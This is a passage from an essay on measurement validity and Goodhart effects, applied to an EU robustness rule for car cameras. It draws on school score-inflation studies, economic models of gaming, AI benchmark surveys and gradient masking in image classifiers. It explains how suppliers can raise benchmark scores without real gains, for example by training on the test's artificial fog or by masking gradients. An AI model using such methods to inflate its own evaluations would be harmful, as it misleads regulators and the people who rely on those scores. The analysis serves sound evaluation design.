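Messick wanted evidence about how test-takers arrive at their answers as well as about the content of the test. For a camera, this would mean checking that a network detects the person in the image and not some sign of where testers tend to place people. He also wanted the scoring method to match the structure of the construct. A plain average over five fog densities does not match it, because good results in thin fog don't help a driver in thick fog.

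Messick treats validity as an evolving property of what scores mean, so testers have to keep checking it. A validation study done before the camera rule would be out of date once suppliers responded to the rule.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden give a simpler account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of this causal link, but they don't make a test valid. In these terms, differences in robustness caused many of the differences in scores before the rule made the score a target, and differences in preparation now cause some of them too.

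The causal account also implies that robustness may not be one attribute. If coping with fog and resisting attacks vary independently, a robustness score has no single attribute to measure, and the European Commission's request for separate standards would be sounder. The account is less useful to a regulator judging an actual score, because the score usually reflects both real improvement and preparation for the test, and the definition doesn't set how much of each is acceptable.

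### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick counted the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence about validity. But he held that a bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If an accurate test reveals real differences and people suffer as a result, he considered that a problem of social policy.

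In *Consequential Validity* (1997), W. James Popham objected to treating the consequences of testing as part of validity. He wanted test developers and users to study consequences, but he thought validity should be about the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the term "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: how well evidence supports the meaning of a score, and how well it supports a particular use. An earlier paper, *Defining and distinguishing validity*, proposes a framework that separates them.

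Suppose the camera rule leads engineers to neglect snow. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes something similar in schools, where teachers whose pupils were tested only on simple skills did not spend time on higher-order thinking. On Messick's view, the neglect of snow counts against validity because it comes from a gap in the test. On Cizek's view, the score could still mean what it always meant, detection under four named disturbances, but the regulator would have to justify separately its use as a pass mark.

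Cizek's separation would let a standards committee answer for the meaning of the score and the Commission for its use, but only while the use leaves the meaning unchanged. Once suppliers train on the fog program, the meaning changes, which matters even on the narrow definition of validity. A regulator therefore can't accept a committee's study of untargeted scores and treat everything suppliers do afterwards as a question of policy.

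### Kane's chain, applied to a robustness certificate

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as the examination of an argument. Anyone who proposes to use a score first states each inference that leads from the test performance to the final decision, along with its assumptions. The next step is to judge whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. Kane's usual chain of inferences is scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

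Generalisation and extrapolation are easy to confuse. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains that Kane's "universe of generalisation" covers the tasks the assessment might reasonably have included. Drawing conclusions about performance outside that range requires extrapolation. For the camera rule, the universe contains every image the laboratory could have made with its four programs, so conclusions about performance in real fog require extrapolation.

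The primer *Validation of educational assessments* lists typical evidence for the inferences, such as rater training for scoring, a sampling strategy for generalisation and an authentic setting for extrapolation. The table adapts this chain of inferences to a certificate that allows a car to be sold because its camera software scored 96 per cent.

| Inference | Claim about the camera | Evidence needed | Possible failure once the score is a target |
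|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 96 per cent is a correct count of the pedestrians the system found | Checks of labels and software, and a rerun by another laboratory | The supplier reports the best of several runs |
| Generalisation | The system would score about 96 on other images made the same way | A sampling plan, enough images, and results from repeated draws | The supplier tunes the system to a fixed set of known images |
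| Extrapolation | A system with this score misses few pedestrians on real roads in bad weather | Tests in real fog, and the correlation between scores and road performance across systems | The supplier trains on the artificial fog, and the earlier correlation weakens |
| Decision | Allowing sales at 95 or above, and refusing them below, does more good than harm | Estimates of the harm from wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and monitoring for side effects | Systems cluster just above 95, and suppliers neglect conditions outside the test |

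Scoring is the easiest inference to protect, since an outside laboratory can repeat the test. Generalisation can also hold if the laboratory draws new images for each product. Extrapolation is much harder to protect because the correlation that supports it usually comes from systems built before developers had a reason to prepare for the test. Once preparation weakens that correlation, new images from the same fog program won't restore it, and the regulator would need road evidence from systems built under the rule. How far the correlation falls depends partly on how easy it is to prepare for the test compared with improving the system.

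A mathematical certificate strengthens one inference in this chain. If the target is certified accuracy, a developer who trains a model to earn more certificates produces the property that the certificates describe, at least on the test images. But the proof doesn't support the remaining inferences from those results to other images, to real roads and to the decision to allow sales.

### What happened when a school district changed its test

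In the late 1980s the American critic John Cannell reported that almost all states and most school districts described their pupils as above average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where every child is above average. Real improvement could explain part of it, because a test publisher sets the national average from a sample of pupils in one year, and most districts can exceed that average later if achievement has improved everywhere.

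Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, investigated whether scores were specific to the test used. They studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district that published its schools' results on a commercial multiple-choice test. The district had used one test, which they call Test C, until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Because the district no longer used it, Test C could serve as an audit test, meaning a second test of the same construct that nobody has had a reason to prepare for.

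The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 means the typical result of a pupil seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. On Test C, repeated in 1990, the median school scored only 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Adjusted to more recent national averages, that score was 3.7, about six months below the district's Test B result that year.

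The median school scored about 3.7 when Test B was new, and about 3.7 three years later on a test it had not prepared for. The comparison is rough because the tests scale grade equivalents differently, but it suggests that much of the rise in Test B scores over those years was specific to that test.

Koretz and colleagues also gave some pupils an "alternate" test that covered the content of Test B in other formats, including open-ended questions. Because these formats might be harder, they first used pupils in two other districts to put the alternate test on the same scale as Test B. Another group took a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The table gives the gaps in months of a school year.

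| Comparison | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1990 against Test C in 1986, median school | 4 lower | 4 lower | 4 lower |
| Test C against Test B in 1990, same pupils | 7 lower | No difference | 2 lower |
| Alternate test against Test B, same pupils | 7 lower | 3 lower | Not tested |
| Parallel form against Test B, same pupils | 1 lower | 1 lower | 1 higher |

Pupils who took both commercial tests in 1990 scored at the 67th national percentile in mathematics on Test B but at the 51st on Test C. The district's published results therefore made pupils who were close to the national average appear well above it.

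The researchers used the parallel form to check whether pupils had scored lower on their tests because they made less effort on tests that didn't count. If so, scores on the parallel form should have fallen too, but they hardly moved. The group was small, with about 135 pupils per subject, and practice on the real test could have hidden a small loss of effort. Still, it is hard to see how such a loss could explain a seven-month difference.

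The parallel form may be the most useful part of the study for a regulator. Pupils did as well on new questions of the same kind as on the original ones, so the inflation can't have come mainly from memorising questions. Their preparation seems to have suited Test B's general content and format. For the camera rule, a parallel form would be a fresh set of images from the same fog program. It would expose a supplier who had memorised the test images, but one who had trained on the program would probably pass it as easily as the original test.

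The gap also varied greatly between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower, while five scored slightly higher on Test C. Subtracting the same amount from every school's score would correct the district's average but leave the schools ranked in the wrong order.

The study covers only one grade in one district, its results are preliminary, and reading scores in 1990 differed little between the two commercial tests. Changes in who attended the schools could explain some of the differences between the tests, although the typical school's minority enrolment barely changed. In this part of their work, Koretz and colleagues used the scores to infer how teachers had prepared pupils and did not observe the preparation itself. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the view that high stakes cause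 inflation, calls the supporting evidence less than abundant and points out that the district and its tests are unidentified. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the comparison. The district had insisted on confidentiality, and another pulled out shortly before testing for fear of being identified.

### Kentucky, Chicago and the national evidence

In the 1990s Kentucky paid schools for improving on the state's own assessment, KIRIS. *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) made a similar comparison, between the gains on KIRIS and results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of pupils take without consequences for their schools. Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a very large gain, while NAEP scores stayed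 flat. In mathematics both rose, but the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times as large. Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly along the lines of NAEP, so differences in content can't easily explain the whole gap.

Some teachers raise scores by changing pupils' answers. Chicago was the first large urban district to introduce a comprehensive accountability system, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched the city's test data for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and answers formed suspicious patterns, such as identical runs. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Even small increases in the incentives made cheating more common.

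The district later retested some of these classrooms under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms but held up in others that had made large gains without suspicious answers. Retesting with the same kind of test was enough to detect the cheating because it had affected particular answer sheets. It would not have detected the inflation in the 1991 study, where pupils really could answer that kind of question.

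Scores on an audit test can rise as well. No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law, made every state hold its schools accountable for test results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) measured the law's effect by comparing NAEP scores in states where such accountability was new with scores in states that already had it. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 of a standard deviation. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, especially among low achievers, but there was no sign of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

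These results rule out the idea that pressure on scores produces only inflation, though scores on the states' own tests may still have been inflated. A target can improve what the test is meant to measure and inflate the score at the same time, and the proportions seem to differ by subject and place.

### Calculating inflation

Researchers can estimate inflation by subtracting the gain on an audit test from the gain on the targeted test:

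I = (T₁ − T₀) − (A₁ − A₀),

where T is the average score on the targeted test, A is the average on the audit test, and 0 and 1 mark the dates before and after the score became a target. All four scores must be on a common scale, usually standard deviations. For Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores, the calculation is about 0.75 minus 0, so nearly the whole gain counts as inflation. In mathematics, about a quarter of the gain carried over to NAEP.

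The calculation assumes that both tests measure the same construct. If the targeted test includes a topic that the audit test leaves out, and teachers teach it well, the formula counts real learning as inflation. It also assumes that nobody has prepared for the audit test, since preparation would raise A and make inflation look smaller. The test-takers must be comparable at both dates, and any difference in effort between the two tests must stay the same.

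Scores from before the target existed are often missing. The 1991 study had none for Test B, so its six-month gap in mathematics is a difference in score levels at one date rather than in gains over time. The gap equals inflation only if pupils would have scored the same on both tests without special preparation. National norms make that plausible for pupils on average, but it may not hold for one district.

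A common scale is especially hard to choose for detection rates, because they can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that after the camera rule the average system improves from 90 to 98 per cent on the official test and from 50 to 62 per cent on an audit in real fog. In percentage points, the audit gain is larger, and the formula gives an inflation of minus 4. But if gains are measured by the share of misses eliminated, the official gain is larger, at 80 per cent compared with 24 per cent on the audit. A regulator would have to choose the scale before seeing the results, or suppliers and critics could each pick the one that suits them.

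Separate audit tests are also expensive, and NAEP covers only some grades in some years. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), Koretz and Béguin proposed a cheaper method, putting audit items inside the targeted test. These items cover the same skills but avoid the recurring features that teachers coach pupils to expect. If results on the ordinary items rise faster than results on the audit items, the difference is an estimate of inflation. Pupils answer both kinds on the same day, so differences in effort matter much less. Testers have to keep replacing the audit items, though, because teachers will start to prepare pupils for those too. Researchers have since built a comparable audit for image corruptions, using corruptions not on the original list.

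### Validity evidence for AI benchmarks

Few AI benchmarks have an audit test, and many come with little evidence for the earlier steps of Kane's chain. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence just a suggestion by the developers that their design better captured what users want.

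Most papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0 per cent compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which are normally needed to generalise from them. To support extrapolation beyond the benchmark, 31.2 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

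Another 35.2 per cent compared the new benchmark with an existing one for a similar ability. This is useful convergent evidence, meaning agreement between measures of the same thing, but a second public benchmark is a poor audit test because developers can prepare for both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks in this way and also checks that a measure does not simply track some other ability, which is called discriminant evidence.

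Safety benchmarks are often narrow in the way Messick described. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 per cent test only predefined, known risks, much as the camera rule tests only four known disturbances. Only 34 per cent specify which risks they leave out. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only measure in 79 per cent, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. A pass-or-fail rule that ignores the level of harm would give the same score to a system that misses a distant pedestrian and one that misses a child directly ahead.

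Benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, have further scoring problems. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. He also cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, an extreme case of a test that is easy for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

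Caban suggests that losses of validity multiply from one stage to the next. If task design preserves 70 per cent of the valid signal, simulation 80 per cent and judging 75 per cent, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 per cent, of the signal remains. He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it relies on the losses being independent. Even as a rough guide, it is a reason not to approve a benchmark just because each stage looks acceptable by itself.

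Staff at the European Commission's research centre, writing in a personal capacity, have raised similar concerns. Their review of about 100 critical studies, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), found recurring problems with construct validity and with gaming, which is effort that raises a score without a matching gain in the construct. They also expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing compliance with Article 15. A standards committee that adopts an existing benchmark for this purpose will often have to do the validation itself, and should collect audit scores before suppliers learn that the benchmark will become a legal requirement.

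## How targeting changes what a score tells a regulator

Audit scores from before a benchmark became a legal requirement show what its results meant at the time. Their meaning afterwards depends on how suppliers respond to the requirement. Economists and computer scientists have modelled such responses, and in most of their models a score loses information once people have a reason to raise it. In some models, under certain conditions, the loss is small or the target makes products better.

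### Four ways for a score and its goal to separate

Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and who permits anything that reaches a threshold on that metric. The camera rule has this form. Manheim and Garrabrant name four mechanisms that can break the link between the metric and the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism requires no misconduct. Suppose each camera system has a quality, its true robustness on the road, on a scale where the average system is at 0 and the variance is 1. Its score is that quality plus random noise with variance 0.25, which comes from such things as the images the laboratory happened to draw. If both follow bell curves, the expected quality of a system that scores s is

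s × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8s.

A score of 1 therefore implies an expected quality of 0.8, because some systems with high scores were lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but a regulator can easily correct for it by requiring a score of 1.25 to get an expected quality of 1.

The extremal mechanism appears when scores go beyond the range researchers have studied. Researchers might compare systems that score between 60 and 90 per cent and find that each extra point goes with fewer missed pedestrians on the road. That relationship may have been curved all along, but too slightly to notice below 90, so that a system at 99 misses more pedestrians than a straight line predicts. Or systems may reach 99 only by a different method, such as filtering out the texture of the artificial fog, in which case the old relationship no longer applies. Only road data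 from systems with very high scores would reveal either problem.

In the causal mechanism, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between scores and road performance. Suppose fog scores predict road performance mainly because some suppliers own far more bad-weather footage than others, and the regulator then gives every supplier the same large library of footage. Scores and road performance both rise, so the library may still have been a good idea. But suppliers now differ much less in the footage they have, so the remaining differences in score predict road performance less well.

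In the adversarial mechanism, a supplier pursues its own goal, such as approval at low cost. It may find something that affects the score and that the regulator had assumed was fixed, such as the fog texture, and change it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A supplier can also exploit the regulator's choice without touching the test. If it keeps only the cheap designs that happen to do well on the four listed disturbances, the rule will favour cheap hardware.

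### Level and ranking

Adding the supplier's response to the earlier model gives

score = quality + gaming + noise,

where gaming is the number of points that test preparation adds without changing quality. Suppose that gaming averages 1 point, has a variance of 1, and is unrelated to quality. The average score is now 1 and the variance of scores is 2.25, so a system that scores 1 has an expected quality of

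(1 − 1)/2.25 = 0.

A score that used to indicate a good system now indicates an average one.

The answer is also 0 if every supplier gains exactly one point, but equal gaming leaves the order of the systems unchanged, so a buyer who wants the best three can choose them as reliably as before. A regulator with a fixed pass mark of 1 has a serious problem in both cases.

| | No gaming | Everyone gains 1 point | Gaming varies between suppliers |
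|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and quality | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Expected quality at a score of 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of systems that pass | 19% | 50% | 50% |
| Average quality of those that pass | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Share of those that pass with below-average quality | 1% | 15% | 27% |

Certification depends on whether a system's score reaches a pass mark, so evidence that a benchmark still ranks systems correctly is not enough to defend that mark. Such evidence can support a leaderboard, which depends only on the order of the scores.

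If gaming adds one point to every score, the regulator can correct for this by raising the pass mark to 2, provided an audit test has shown the size of the gain. No new pass mark can correct for gaming that varies between suppliers. If the regulator raised the mark until only 19 per cent of systems passed, as before, the average quality of those systems would be 0.96 instead of 1.29, because some would pass only because their suppliers were good at preparing for the test.

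*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives another reason rankings can deteriorate, which is that an AI benchmark gets noisier as it ages. A test item separates systems best when its difficulty is close to what the leading systems can do, and less well once developers have seen it or something like it. As systems improve, the easy items stop separating them, and random variation accounts for more of the remaining differences. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate how fast this happens. A regulator may not mind if the camera test stops separating excellent systems from very good ones, as long as it still separates acceptable systems from bad ones.

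### Effort moves towards whatever the test measures

The model treats quality as a single number, but a car's camera has to cope with snow as well as fog. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A stronger reward for a measured task leads the employee to work more on it and, if the tasks compete for time and attention, less on the unmeasured ones. This helps explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as a puzzle for earlier theory.

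Suppose a supplier has 100 engineer-months to divide between fog and snow, and that drivers value each kind of work at 10 times the square root of the months spent on it. With no rule, the supplier does best by spending 50 months on each, which is worth 141 to drivers. If a rule doubles what fog work is worth to the supplier, the best split for the supplier becomes 80 months on fog and 20 on snow. The value to drivers of the fog work rises by about a quarter, the value of the snow work falls by more than a third, and the total drops to 134.

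Nobody in this example has gamed anything. The cars really are better in fog, and an audit on a foggy road would confirm it. The regulator would have to test in snow to notice the loss.

The loss also depends on the two tasks competing. A supplier might respond to the rule by hiring more engineers instead of taking them from the snow team. If the footage it collects to improve performance in fog also includes snow, rewarding fog work could improve performance in both conditions.

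### Higher stakes mean less information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) separates two things that a result can reveal about someone. The natural action is what the person would do if nobody were judging, and gaming ability is how easily the person can push the result above that. As the stakes rise, results reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, put this in a formula:

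score = natural action + m × β × gaming ability,

where β is the weight that the decision-maker gives the score and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. If the natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1, the score explains 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in natural actions. A score that nobody acts on (β = 0) explains all of it, while a weight of 1 reduces this to half.

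A decision-maker who ignores this response starts with a weight of 1, since the score was perfectly accurate before anyone acted on it. Re-estimating the weight from new data then gives 0.5. People game less at that weight, so the next estimate is 0.8. The estimates settle near 0.68, where the weight matches the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik show that decisions would be more accurate if the decision-maker committed to a weight below 0.68.

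The same reasoning applies to the camera rule. If approval becomes twice as valuable and every supplier's gaming doubles in response, the share of the variance in scores due to quality falls from 44 to 19 per cent, while gaming accounts for 76 per cent. A score of 1 then implies slightly below-average quality (−0.19). If the value of approval and every supplier's gaming halve instead, quality accounts for 67 per cent of the variance, and a score of 1 implies a quality of 0.33.

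*Muddled Information* also shows that giving a result to more observers can make it less useful to those who already had it. If insurers and public buyers start to use the camera score, suppliers have more to gain from raising it. The score then becomes less informative to the regulator, even though the rule hasn't changed.

The formula assumes that the decision changes smoothly with the score, but certification is usually pass or fail. It also treats all preparation as gaming, which is too pessimistic if some of it improves the product.

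### When a target produces real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can make improvement the best strategy. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework, and the student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating earns more points than studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points, while an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

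Whether grading can induce the desired effort depends on how much other effort it takes to earn the same marks. To match an hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so studying takes 20 minutes less. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would be enough, or 48 minutes in total. Then no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make the student only study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a version of this for any number of tasks and measures. They also show that if any such scheme can induce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

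For the camera rule, this suggests combining the fog images with a road trial. A supplier can tune its system to the fog program or rehearse the trial route, but collecting real bad-weather footage improves both scores. Although each test is easy to game on its own, requiring both could make honest work the way to pass with the least effort. The regulator would need to know roughly how much each kind of effort adds to each score, which the model assumes is known.

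In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who want only a reasonably high chance of passing, and who may not fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect the result. Their position is closer to that of a supplier facing a new standard.

A regulator also needs a way to tell improvement from gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) bases the distinction on cause and effect. People respond to a rule by making the changes that benefit them most relative to the effort involved. If those changes raise true quality on average, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The paper gives the example of a company that prefers programmers who contribute to open-source software.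 This preference will produce better programmers if contributing makes people more skilled, but only more contributions if skilled people simply tend to contribute more. Data on who contributes and who is skilled can look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to produce improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause which. A standards committee therefore can't choose a good target from correlations alone. It needs experiments, or engineering knowledge of why some systems do better in fog.

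However, a measure can be a useful target without being a cause of quality. A higher fog score doesn't by itself make a car safer, but if the cheapest way to raise the score is to collect better footage, suppliers will collect it and their cars will improve. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which changing the underlying cause and the measured feature together costs less than changing the measured feature alone.

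Their definition is generous, since a rule counts as encouraging improvement even if quality rises only slightly and gaming accounts for nearly all of the rise in scores. How much of the rise comes from each matters a lot. Suppose the camera rule raises every system's quality by 0.5 and gaming adds another 0.5 to every score. A score of 1 now implies a quality of 0.5, down from 0.8, so the score is less trustworthy. But half of all systems now pass, up from 19 per cent, and the average quality of those that pass is 1.21, close to the original 1.29. A regulator who looked only at score inflation would judge this rule a failure, although drivers would be better off under it.

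### How hard developers push

A supplier who trains 10,000 versions of a system and submits the highest-scoring one selects on that score much more severely than a rule that passes a fifth of the market. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens as such selection becomes stricter. They model the measure as the true goal plus an independent error. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are, which is described by the tail of the error distribution. Such errors are extremely rare under a bell curve but much more common under a power law.

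| True goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving, and the correlation among top candidates fades very slowly |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal improves, then stops improving |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal | The measure becomes almost perfect among top candidates |
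| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated among top candidates |

The negative correlation follows from how power laws behave. Suppose quality can't exceed 1 and a candidate needs a score of at least 10 to pass. Every passing candidate had a very large error in its favour, and worse candidates needed larger ones. When a power-law error has to be large, it tends to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to that size, so worse candidates overshoot by more. With one typical power law, passing candidates score 15 on average if their quality is 0 and 14.5 if it is 1.

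El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide for thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is about 14 per cent. They also construct a case where the worst options have the thickest-tailed errors and stricter selection makes the expected result worse without limit.

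One simulation sampled 100,000 settings for an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure used to score the settings underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. The paper presents the example as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

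It isn't clear which row of the table describes robustness scores. Percentages can't have a true power-law tail, since no score can be wrong by more than 100 points. Still, a few of the defences that Croce and Hein retested had published scores that were far more inflated than the rest, and anyone choosing the highest published scores would have risked choosing those. Testing with a standard set of strong attacks removes many such errors, which should make it safer to select on the score.

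### Crowding at the pass mark

A pass-or-fail rule gives a supplier no reason to score higher than the pass mark. If gaming takes any money or effort, only suppliers that would otherwise fail will do it. Suppose, in the worked model, that each supplier can add up to one point but adds only what it needs to reach the pass mark of 1. The systems that would have scored between 0 and 1, about 31 per cent of the market, now all score exactly 1. Their expected quality is 0.37, compared with 0.8 for systems that score 1 without gaming. A supplier whose system scores 2 has no reason to game, so the system's expected quality is still 1.6. Gaming therefore makes the score a worse guide to quality mainly around the pass mark, where the regulator relies on it most.

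Economists call this pile-up bunching. They measure it by comparing the number of products near a threshold with the number expected from a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese cars. Japan's fuel-economy requirement drops in steps as a vehicle's weight increases, so a carmaker whose model is just too light for the next step can get an easier target by adding weight. Ito and Sallee found large clusters of models around the weights where the requirement drops. They estimate that the rules led carmakers to add an average of 110 kilograms to 10 per cent of vehicles. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a collision. By a rough calculation, the added danger costs about $1 billion a year.

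In these cases, carmakers changed the feature that determined which target applied to them, without inflating the fuel-economy measure itself. Robustness rules could have a similar weakness, because the AI Act's preamble ties the required level of performance to a system's intended purpose. A supplier might declare that its camera is for clear weather only and so face an easier test, even if customers still use it in the rain.

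Thresholds don't always have this effect. Ito and Sallee cite work by Sneeringer and Key, who found that livestock farms had shrunk to stay below the size at which stricter federal rules applied. They also cite Becker and Henderson, who found no sign that firms had changed size to escape the US Clean Air Act, although some had moved to areas where it was less strict.

Bunching in camera scores would show that suppliers were responding to the pass mark, but not how. A supplier who made real improvements until its system reached 95 per cent, then stopped, would get about the same score as one who had tuned its system to the fog program. An audit test on the systems just above the mark could tell them apart.

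### When erosion should be small

A measure can remain good after it becomes a target. If everyone games a benchmark equally, the rankings don't change. And if a measure's error is thin-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the measure can stay almost perfect even when only the very highest scores are selected.

A target can make a score more informative if better suppliers are also better at gaming. So far the worked model has assumed that gaming is unrelated to quality, which lowers the correlation between score and quality from 0.89 to 0.67. If gaming and quality have a correlation of 0.5 instead, the correlation between score and quality is 0.83. If they rise together perfectly, it reaches 0.97, higher than without any gaming, because gaming then spreads the scores of good and bad systems further apart while the noise stays the same. The average score still rises,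 so the regulator would still have to move the pass mark.

If the worse suppliers game more instead, with a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming, the correlation between score and quality falls to 0.45. Frankel and Kartik consider both patterns plausible in different settings. Good schooling and help with test preparation often go together, whereas online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also sell poorer products. Camera suppliers could fit either pattern. A large firm may have both the best engineers and the best test team, while a struggling one may spend its limited money on passing the test.

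A score should lose little validity when improving the product is the cheapest way to raise it and approval isn't worth much more than the cost of honest compliance. A pass mark on a fixed, public list of image disturbances does badly on both counts, because training on artificial fog is cheap compared with collecting real footage and approval can open the whole EU market. A target based on mathematical certificates does better on the first, since developers have no cheap substitute for the stability it rewards.

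The slogan also exaggerates how completely a score fails. In the worked model, gaming would need almost nine times the variance of quality before quality accounted for less than a tenth of the variance in scores. A fixed pass mark fails much more easily, because systems of average quality pass once everyone gains one point from gaming.

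## Raising a robustness score without a matching gain in robustness

In the worked model, gaming adds points to a score, but the model doesn't specify where those points come from. Research on image classifiers has documented two sources. Some defences stop the test's attack from working but leave the model as easy to fool as before. Some training methods use images altered in ways that resemble the test's disturbances, so the model improves more on those disturbances than on others. Developers can do either without bad faith, and most of those involved seem to have believed their scores.

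### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD use the gradient of the model's loss to find harmful changes. Gradient masking occurs when that gradient is missing or misleading, so the search fails even though harmful changes exist within the budget. Someone looking for the top of a staircase by measuring the slope under one foot would have a similar problem, because each step is flat and they would stop at the bottom.

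*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can raise a robustness score without a matching gain in robustness. It can include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. It can add randomness, so that a single measurement of the gradient is unreliable. Or it can pass the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. In all three cases, images that fool the model still exist. An attacker can find them by replacing an operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, averaging over many random draws, or choosing an attack that doesn't use gradients.

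A developer can mask gradients without meaning to. Thermometer encoding is a defence whose designers thought networks were easy to fool because they respond too linearly to their input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and the designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked images until it labels them correctly. They reported a robust accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' attack, then reduced it to 30 per cent with their own. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 per cent. The encoding had raised the reported score and made the model less robust, probably because the model had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

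Testers can check for some symptoms of masking with little effort. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so an attack that still fails without a limit is a bad attack. When there is a limit, raising it should make attacks succeed more often, and random changes shouldn't reveal failures that a gradient search missed. These checks don't catch every case, and a better attack could still succeed against a model that passes them.

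### Re-tests between 2018 and 2020

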